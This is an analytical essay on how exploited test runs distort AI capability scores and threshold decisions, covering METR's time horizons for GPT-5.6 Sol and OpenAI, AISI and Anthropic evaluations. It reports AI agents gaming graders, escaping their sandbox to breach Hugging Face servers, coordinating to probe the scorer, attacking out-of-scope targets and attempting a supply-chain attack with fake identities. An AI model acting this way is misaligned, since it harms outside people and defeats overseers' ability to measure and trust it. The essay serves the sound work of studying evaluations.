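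The estimate of more than 270 hours far exceeds 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable. It comes from extending the curve well past the tasks Sol attempted. It also credits Sol with full ability to do tasks whose answers Sol had extracted from the environment.

The estimate of 71 hours is also above 16 hours, and it is based on less evidence because several long tasks had no runs left. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work. METR calculates its intervals largely by drawing many random sets of tasks and fitting the curve to each. With so few long tasks left, some of these sets probably contained hardly any tasks that Sol had failed, which made the fitted horizon very large.

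The estimate of 11.3 hours looks like the most trustworthy of the three because it is the only one within the suite's range and has the narrowest interval. But it depends on the assumption that Sol would have failed every task on which it used an exploit. The true horizon is longer if Sol could have done some of those tasks without an exploit, and it could be shorter if the audit missed some exploits.

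The intervals don't include this uncertainty. The range of 5 to 40 hours reflects chance in the tasks and runs, and assumes that exploits should count as failures. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the range but wouldn't show what Sol could do without exploits. Running Sol on repaired versions of the long tasks would give evidence of that, even if METR could repair only a few.

### Choosing a rule

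Counting exploited runs as failures is most justified when the evaluator wants to know whether a model does its work as instructed. A programmer who asks for a bug fix and receives a disabled check still has the bug. Failing these runs also stops a model from gaining points by cheating and avoids crediting it with an ability it hasn't shown. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued that disqualifying the 14 cases was fair because they were genuine and unambiguous cheating.

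Fairness matters most when evaluators rank models, and less when they want to know the most a model could do, because a model may have been able to honestly complete a task it exploited. Claude Fable 5.1 honestly passed many of the tasks that Fable 5 had exploited, which is one reason to doubt that *q* is usually close to zero.

Counting exploited runs as successes is a poor way to estimate honest ability, but it is a useful check. On an ordinary benchmark, it gives the highest score the model could have earned honestly on those runs, unless failed exploits also made the model fail tasks it would otherwise have passed. If counting exploits as failures leads to the same conclusion, the evaluator does not need to know *q*. METR used this check for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting exploits as successes can also be the right rule when the exploit requires the skill under test, as when a model hacks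 the test system during a hacking evaluation.

Discarding works best when exploits are rare and have little to do with how hard the task is. CAISI suggests reviewing transcripts and discarding the affected runs by hand when violations are rare. If violations are common and affect many tasks, it suggests adding a language-model judge to the scoring system to mark those runs as failures automatically.

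This is sensible practical advice, although the two halves are not equally safe. Suppose a model has 300 honest passes, 297 honest failures and 3 exploited runs. Its score is 50.0% if the exploits count as failures, 50.3% if the evaluator discards them and 50.5% if they count as successes. The choice hardly matters, so the evaluator may as well use the simplest method. (A few exploited runs can still matter for a time horizon if they fall on the longest tasks.)

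When exploits are common, discarding exploited runs removes too much data, and reviewing each one by hand may take too long. Automatically counting them as failures avoids both problems and treats every model the same way, but it can also understate ability the most when exploits are common. If a model passes 30% of its runs honestly and another 40% with exploits, it could have passed anywhere from 30% to 70% without exploits, but its score under this rule is 30%.

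An automatic judge's false alarms also count as failures. The GPT-5.4 monitor that Mohl and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 16% of sound runs. If a judge with that error rate scored a model that passed every run without cheating, the model would receive 84%. METR avoids most of this error because people review the flags and rescore a run only if the cheating is unambiguous. Doubtful cases therefore keep their passes, so METR's standard rule is less strict in practice than "count exploits as failures" suggests.

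The most useful report would probably give two scores, one counting exploited runs as failures and the other counting them as successes, along with the number of exploited runs on each task. Readers could then see how much the score depends on *q* and which tasks account for the difference. If the difference is large, repairing and rerunning those tasks is probably worthwhile.

### METR's longer task suite

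METR has since published new results with a larger set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

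Longer tasks address one problem with the Sol estimates. If a suite contains enough tasks that take a person several days, evaluators no longer have to infer a 70-hour horizon from tasks that take less than a day. Each exploited run also has less influence when more runs are of similar length. But longer tasks don't reveal *q*. If a model uses an exploit in every run of a week-long task, the evaluator still knows just as little about its honest ability.

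The open-ended tasks may be harder to exploit, at least where people do the grading. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. A model can't pass a task like this by reading a stored answer or disabling a test, although it could still mislead its graders. Human grading is slow, which limits how many runs an evaluator can score.

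The new suite has already produced much longer horizons. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time of the horizon at roughly 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, three and a half times Sol's 11.3 hours, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Part of the gap may also reflect how often each model used exploits. METR's standard rule counts exploited runs as failures, so a model that stops using exploits can gain a longer horizon without becoming more capable, because some of those runs can become honest passes.

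## When an exploit is evidence of a dangerous capability

In a hacking evaluation, exploiting the test environment may itself be hacking. If a model fails to break into the practice server but breaks into the machine that runs the test, scoring the run as zero leaves out the most worrying thing the model did.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes an early example from a capture-the-flag challenge given to an early version of o1. A bug had kept the target from starting, so the model had nothing to attack. It found that the software managing the test machines had been left open to it by mistake, and used that software to get the flag. OpenAI called this benign and similar to ordinary system administration, but noted that the model had acquired more access once its goal proved impossible. OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk Low, the lowest of its four levels at the time, and treated the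 run as an observation about the model's behaviour.

### The case for counting the exploit, and the reply

A run in which a model exploits its test environment may be evidence of skill, because the environment is real software. The designer of a capture-the-flag task usually plants a flaw that they know a competent attacker can find, whereas flaws in the environment are accidental, and its engineers usually try to avoid them. A model that finds an accidental flaw without a hint has arguably done something harder than the task, and recording only a failure hides this.

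One argument against treating an exploit as evidence of a dangerous capability is that each task measures a particular skill. ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation that OpenAI uses, measures whether a model can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. If a model gets the flag some other way, the result gives no evidence of whether it could have exploited the intended vulnerability. The test environment may also be unusually easy to attack, because evaluators often build it for convenience. The opening that o1 found was a configuration mistake that a well-run company might not make.

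These arguments are compatible, because one is about the task's score and the other is about the model's broader abilities. A run that fails the task can still be evidence that the model is close to a capability threshold, possibly a different one from the one under test. For example, hacking the grader of a biology test may be evidence of a model's hacking ability, though not of its knowledge of biology.

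How much an exploit reveals depends on three questions:

- Did it need the skill that the threshold names?
- Would the same opening exist in a realistic attack?
- Does the model succeed repeatedly?

GPT-4o passed one CVE-Bench task by flooding the server with data. Flooding a server doesn't require finding or exploiting a vulnerability, which is what OpenAI's cyber thresholds are about, so passing this way isn't evidence of that skill, however often models do it. The answers to the second and third questions are still at least partly yes, because real attackers do flood servers and several models found similar loopholes on the benchmark.

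OpenAI (2026) disclosed a less trivial case in August. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, was running capture-the-flag tasks that it had mistakenly left connected to the internet. One fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. The weakness was realistic because it was on a real site, but OpenAI says the model appeared to use a basic vulnerability, so the break-in is evidence of ordinary hacking skill and not of the ability to defeat hardened systems.

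### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was far more demanding. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on agents, which were separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, each working on its own task with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they reached it through previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines.

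This clearly required skills included in the cyber thresholds. OpenAI concluded that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". That is close to part of its definition of Critical capability, which describes a model that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

The opening was also realistic, at least at Hugging Face, a working company with its own defences. The agents used login credentials that people had accidentally published online, which a human attacker could also have used. Getting out of OpenAI's environment depended more on the test setup, because the agents shared a service through which they could see and contact one another.

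It is harder to say whether the models succeeded repeatedly, because agents that reproduced several steps of the attack in separate runs had often learned the method from other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

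The breach is therefore strong evidence of what a large group of agents can do, but weaker evidence of what any one of them can do alone. Which capability matters for a threshold depends on how many copies of the model an attacker can run. A criminal who can afford hundreds should worry a developer even if a single copy is harmless.

The agents also had a much easier way to pass. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks. METR understands that OpenAI did not check how an agent obtained its flag, so these flags would have earned passes. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The simple exploit could have pushed ExploitGym scores towards 100% without the far more dangerous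 attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the target through the specified vulnerability. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On a truly impossible task the honest success rate is zero, so counting an exploited pass as a failure gives the right score, but the score doesn't show what the agents did instead.

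OpenAI appears to have treated the breach as a failure of security and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) rather than as new evidence about the model's capabilities. In August, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical. That rating seems defensible for Sol, because although one Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had developed and ran code on a different Hugging Face server, the server's access limits stopped it from going much further.

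The internal research model carried out most of the breach, so the breach is better evidence of its abilities. OpenAI never intended to release this model and stopped all training and use of it on 25 July. Its rating would still matter, because a model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development.

### Attacks that failed

Other exploits are better evidence of what models will try than of what they can do. In the cyber task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have worked against less secure infrastructure. The attempt shows that the model could plan such an attack and carry out the first steps, but because it failed, it is weak evidence that the model could finish one. AISI reported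 the case in its study of cheating, separately from its capability results, and did not score it.

A more serious incident followed in late July, when AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. AISI ran seven models 122 times with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

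In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that others will install. It proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The attack's first step was realistic, since the model approached real developers on a public platform. But the attack never succeeded, and AISI found no real-world harm from it. In some runs, a misworded prompt had led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its rules, although AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions. AISI described the incident as a finding about behaviour, gave no capability score for it, and said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

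In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, giving it a summary of its work so far and a simulated internet. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in every sample, even when it would say, if asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

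These experiments measure what evaluators call propensity, or how readily a model does something, rather than whether it can do it. Propensity can change greatly without any change in capability. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often models attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from its products, though the models' hacking skill was presumably the same.

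A model's propensity hardly matters for a threshold on misuse by people, because the person supplies the intention. It matters much more for a threshold like Anthropic's on sabotage by misaligned AI systems, where the model would have to act on its own initiative. The same incident can therefore be weak evidence for a cyber threshold but important evidence for a sabotage threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated targets

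In September, two months before the follow-up on Mythos 5, AISI published results from an evaluation it had built around the behaviour it saw in July. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 scenarios in which a model faces a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, the tools and the open-source maintainers. AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards for the test.

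Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. But Souly and colleagues count every run in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to a project outside the test's scope, even if the simulated maintainer blocked it.

The 29.2% is therefore not a success rate for supply-chain attacks. Even when a simulated maintainer accepted the code, this showed only that one language model had persuaded another. A real maintainer might have rejected the code, and the code might not have worked.

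It is also not purely a measure of propensity, because many runs ended before the final stage when the model could not get through a simulated check for human users or obtain a disposable email address. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol may come from Astra's greater ability to get past these obstacles rather than a greater readiness to attack. With a larger budget, more runs might have reached the final stage.

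The rate also depended heavily on the instructions. In the ten scenarios that most often produced attacks in early testing, Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra did so in 4 of 49. AISI also suspects that Astra may have behaved differently in some runs because it detected signs of a simulation.

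OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. Astra's system card describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, by OpenAI's count, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be correct, since a model that stays within clear limits may still try to get around vague ones when it gets stuck. AISI's result with the added sentence fits this explanation but doesn't explain why Sol attacked less often than Astra in the same scenarios.

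AISI and OpenAI both present these as results of alignment tests. Neither used the 29.2% figure to change a capability score. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity before AISI published its findings.

### Why one incident cannot give a success rate

A single verified break-in shows that a model can break in, at least under those conditions. To estimate its success rate, an evaluator would also need to know how many genuine opportunities the model had, and an incident rarely provides that number. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in the experiments that led to the breach. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 worked together on the attack. Dividing one breach by any of these numbers would not give an agent's chance of success.

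The runs may also influence one another. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. In its one such run, Sol used a login token that the other developer's agent had left exposed. Without this material, the later agents might have acted differently, so we can't treat the 78 runs as independent trials.

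Even when runs are independent, a single success leaves the true success rate very uncertain. If a model breaks out once in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate were at the lower end, and more than a 99% chance if it were at the upper end. One incident is therefore weak evidence of how much an attacker would gain from the model.

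Evaluators can get a success rate by turning the skill behind the exploit into its own task and repeating it. Irregular does something like this in FrontierCyber, where models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws or prescribed route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite. These results are better evidence of Astra's ability to attack hardened targets than any number of accidental break-outs would be, because they include the failures.

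### Reporting the exploit as a second result

An evaluator can report an exploit separately from the score on the intended task, rather than ignoring it or counting it as a pass. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, passes 40 as intended and breaks into the test infrastructure in five others. The evaluator would report a score of 40% and, separately, the five break-ins, describing what the model reached, what skill this took, whether other agents helped and whether a real target would have the same weakness. Adding the five to the 40 would give a score of 45%, which describes neither ability accurately.

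No major evaluator appears to do this routinely, but several do part of it. AISI publishes cheating rates separately from its capability scores, but those rates count attempts and don't measure the skill involved. METR's alternative time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much exploits affect the estimate, but counting exploits as passes gives the same credit for copying an answer as for breaking into a server.

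In one test, Astra had to build attacks from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol, and reported separately that Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The benchmark was not designed to measure such discoveries, but they are more relevant to the Critical threshold than another successful attack on a disclosed vulnerability would have been.

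AISI faced a related problem with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened and given no planted route of attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

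AISI kept the passes and narrowed the claim. It describes the models as starting from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who is already inside the network but has no login details. This seems fair, because the error removed only the first stage of the attack and the models consistently completed the rest. The results are evidence of what the Astra models can do once inside a network like this one, but not of whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

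## From a distorted score to a threshold decision

An error in a score changes a threshold decision only if it moves the score across the level at which the developer would act. Suppose a developer treats a 50% pass rate on a set of hacking tasks as a sign that a model may be dangerous. One model scores 20% if runs in which it exploited the environment count as failures, and 35% if they count as successes. Both scores are below 50%, so the developer doesn't need to know which is closer to the truth. Another model scores 40% under the first rule and 60% under the second. The decision then depends on the scoring rule, and the developer needs better evidence before relying on either number.

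OpenAI already makes this comparison for a related problem. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests can score poorly on biology tests by refusing questions they could answer correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives two scores for each of the four biology tests tied to its High threshold, and the second counts every refusal as correct. The indicative thresholds come from human experts' scores.

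| Biology test | Original score | Score with refusals as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge of lab work | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals are scored changes the result only on the tacit-knowledge test, where one score is above the threshold and the other is below it. OpenAI uses the higher score, so it counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. As a precaution, it treats the model as High in biology.

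### Why failing exploited runs is not the cautious choice

In PostTrainBench Lite, a shortened version of PostTrainBench, OpenAI uses a language-model judge to look for cheating and gives a reward of zero to any run the judge classes as cheating. Refusals raise a similar difficulty, since in both cases the evaluator doesn't see an honest attempt. But OpenAI scores refusals at an upper bound on what the model can do, and exploits at a lower bound.

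Counting exploited runs as failures is fair when the aim is to rank models. However, a threshold decision usually depends on whether a model might be dangerous, and this rule makes it easier for a dangerous model to stay below the threshold. If a model passes 30 of 100 hacking tasks without exploits and another 25 with them, its score under this rule is 30%. The model might have passed as many as 55 without exploits, which would put it above a 50% warning level.

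### METR's risk conclusion for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a conclusion can hold under either rule. METR was concerned about AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and about AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans, which METR calls rogue replication. Either danger could arise before a company releases a model, so METR also considered models OpenAI might develop over the following six months.

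METR's standard rule gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the most generous treatment of exploits and broken tasks gave about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered even the higher figure, which had a confidence interval of 2 to 17.4 hours, "far from concerning".

To judge the next six months, METR resampled its data many times. For each sample, it estimated the model's time horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, then extrapolated that growth. It assumed that OpenAI might already have had a similarly capable model 60 days earlier. METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other reasonable projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and considered even 20 hours too short for either danger.

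METR's argument for this last step depends on how reliable such a model would be. With a 20-hour horizon, it would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, and probably more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take a person a day. A tenfold speed-up would need almost full automation of engineering, because in some areas checking and correcting a program takes more than a tenth as long as writing it. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tests. Some agents could solve hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

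The conclusion about the model itself seems sound, since even the top of the wider interval, 17.4 hours, is below 20. As further evidence, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand rather than with an automatic grader. The models failed all five attempts at each project.

The six-month forecast has a smaller margin for error than the estimate for the current model, which a reader could easily miss. The most generous scoring nearly doubles the model's time horizon, and if the projection rose in proportion, METR's worst case would be about 26 hours instead of 13. Counting exploits as successes without removing the broken tasks would bring it to about 18.5 hours. METR's report has no projection under either rule, and these figures are rough because the same changes would also raise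 the horizons of earlier models, which could alter the growth rate. Also, 20 hours is not the point at which METR thinks danger begins.

Smith's figures for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April 2026, suggest that the worst case held. The lower figure of 5.7 hours and the higher one of about 13 hours are both below 13 hours 25 minutes, the higher one only just.

A wide margin also cannot protect against false information. METR relied on several unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that the company had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results.

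### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule did matter. By the standard METR had used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model with a horizon of up to 20 hours was not yet dangerous. Sol's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when exploits counted as failures, but far above 20 hours under both alternative scoring rules. The confidence interval for the 11.3-hour estimate also extended far above 20 hours.

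METR therefore set its measurement aside. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It concluded from this that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

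The trend makes the highest estimate for Sol implausible. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. To reach 270 hours by June 2026, the horizon would have had to double about once a month, whereas 11.3 hours implies a doubling every three and a half months or so, close to the recent pace. (METR changed its task suite between the two evaluations, so this comparison is approximate.)

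But a trend describes earlier models, and evaluators test a new one partly to find out whether it has broken the trend. The trend is also not fully independent of the problem with Sol's score. If its points come from METR's own chart, they were scored under the same rule for exploits, so the trend would be too low wherever that rule understated a model's ability.

The benchmark scores are more direct evidence, but METR doesn't name the benchmarks. OpenAI's own tests of Sol give some idea of what such scores can show. In one, Sol had to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. In another, Sol improved the training of a small language model, which OpenAI says does not show that Sol can run training at the largest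 scale.

Exploits can distort these tests as well. AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In some runs, Sol appeared to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to get past the checks it expected. A judge that caught such an exploit would set the run's score to zero, which could understate the model's ability. A low score on a benchmark with this rule is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the model lacks an ability.

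The substitute evidence seems good enough for METR's conclusion, mainly because the Critical threshold is so high. It requires fully automated research or an enormous acceleration, and a model only slightly ahead of its competitors would be unlikely to provide either. The evidence would be much weaker support for a claim that Sol was below the High threshold, which is closer. METR made no finding about the High threshold, but OpenAI did, and its update on the model's August release again placed Sol below High in self-improvement.

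Setting the measurement aside also made METR more dependent on OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

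OpenAI summarizes the evaluation in the GPT-5.6 system card but leaves out all three time horizons and the argument from the trend. It mentions that METR also considered reports of incidents as evidence. It also suggests that Sol's cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. This may be true, but it doesn't help a reader estimate what Sol could have done without exploits.

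### How OpenAI reached its decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra's hacking ability relied much less on a disputed score. For comparison, OpenAI had placed Sol below Critical two months earlier based on tests that ran the model for days at a time against widely used, hardened software, including browsers. OpenAI reported that Sol found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its benchmarks don't cover every use of a model or every tool people might combine with it.

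On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but didn't describe either. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence". The firm designation came on 1 September.

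The evidence OpenAI then published falls into three groups.

**Automated tests.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model builds attacks on known vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI thinks this score may be too high. On one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the vulnerability it was given, then used another one it had memorized in training. So OpenAI built a test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Astra also succeeded on 10 of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, which mostly use previously unknown flaws, while Sol succeeded on one.

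**Expert-led assessments.** OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. They supervised it but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

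Irregular, an outside tester, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave each of these, or what score on its cyber tests would indicate Critical capability. The expert-led assessments probably mattered most, because they come closest to the wording of the threshold and Sol had failed to produce a complete browser attack. They are also hard to distort by exploiting the test environment, since experts can run the attack against the real browser to see whether it works. The missing protections could have inflated the result, but OpenAI corrected the environment and repeated the test. METR would have needed to do the same for Sol's long tasks.

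The evidence does not fully show that Astra meets the threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes only two expert-led targets, and Irregular's result suggests that the best-defended systems were still out of reach. OpenAI regards its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do, so it was reasonable to designate the model Critical without waiting for more examples. But the designation rested on a judgement about what a few impressive successes imply, not on a score.

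### What the system cards disclose

OpenAI's card for Astra describes four ways in which a flaw or an exploit could have affected a capability test, and treats them differently.

| Test | Flaw or exploit | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | The model gets the flag without using the intended vulnerability | No credit |
| PostTrainBench Lite | The model trains on the held-out test data or cheats in another way | Reward of zero |
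| ExploitBench | The model remembers a different known vulnerability | Full credit, with a warning that scores may be too high |
| Protein binding | Test versions of the model learned from a variable's name that each question had one correct answer | OpenAI is retiring the test |

The capability assessment doesn't give the number of affected runs for any of these exploits, so readers can't see what Astra would have scored under another rule for exploits, although they can for refusals. The leak on the protein test evidently didn't inflate the final result, because Astra scored 0%.

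The missing numbers matter most when a score is close to a threshold. OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78.05% on the research-debugging test, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI describes this score as below its indicative threshold but doesn't state the threshold in the text. Each bug accounts for about 2.4 percentage points, so if the threshold were 80%, rescoring one bug as solved would move Astra above it.

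The GPT-5.6 system card does report that an outside evaluator, AISI, detected attempts to cheat in 12% of Sol's cyber runs and 15% of GPT-5.5's. The Decoder later gave AISI's figures as 12.6% and 11.4%, which makes Sol's rate the higher one. AISI revised its monitor several times, which may explain the change. Both sets of figures count attempts and don't show how many passes OpenAI or AISI removed.

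Anthropic bases its threshold findings more on expert judgement and on measures of its own research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model can help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but doesn't reach the threshold for novel ones, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. On AI research, Anthropic argues that the model is far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. It says external testing produced consistent findings.

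Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The evidence on biology for this model includes trials with teams of experts, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes some of the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

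An exploit of an automatic grader would have little effect on a trial like this. But participants may misjudge what they could have done alone, and someone still has to decide which result would be bad enough to cross a threshold. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but complains that Anthropic has not clearly said what higher number would have crossed it.

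The same commentator disputes Anthropic's finding on AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of progress. If the two figures measure the same thing, the estimate is just below the threshold and its upper end is well above it. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in ability. The uncertainty here comes from the difficulty of measuring research productivity, so better audits of exploited runs would not reduce it.

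Misbehaviour during tests has affected at least one of Anthropic's risk findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. By September, Anthropic had added impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

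### The cost of each error

If a score is too high, a developer may restrict a model that doesn't need it. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra show how such restrictions affect users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. For customers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, so some defenders of computer systems had to wait for a tool that would help them.

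If a score is too low, the developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. This is probably a worse error than restricting a model unnecessarily, because the developer can relax a restriction after a few weeks but can't undo a major attack.

A simple calculation shows how this difference affects the evidence a developer should require. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *L* the expected harm from releasing such a model without safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If the safeguards work, using them is cheaper on average when

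*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the harm would be 20 times the cost, safeguards are worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 5%. Nobody knows *L* precisely, but for the harms in these frameworks it is presumably much larger than *C*. This supports OpenAI's decision in August to tighten controls when it had not shown that Astra had Critical capability but could not rule it out.

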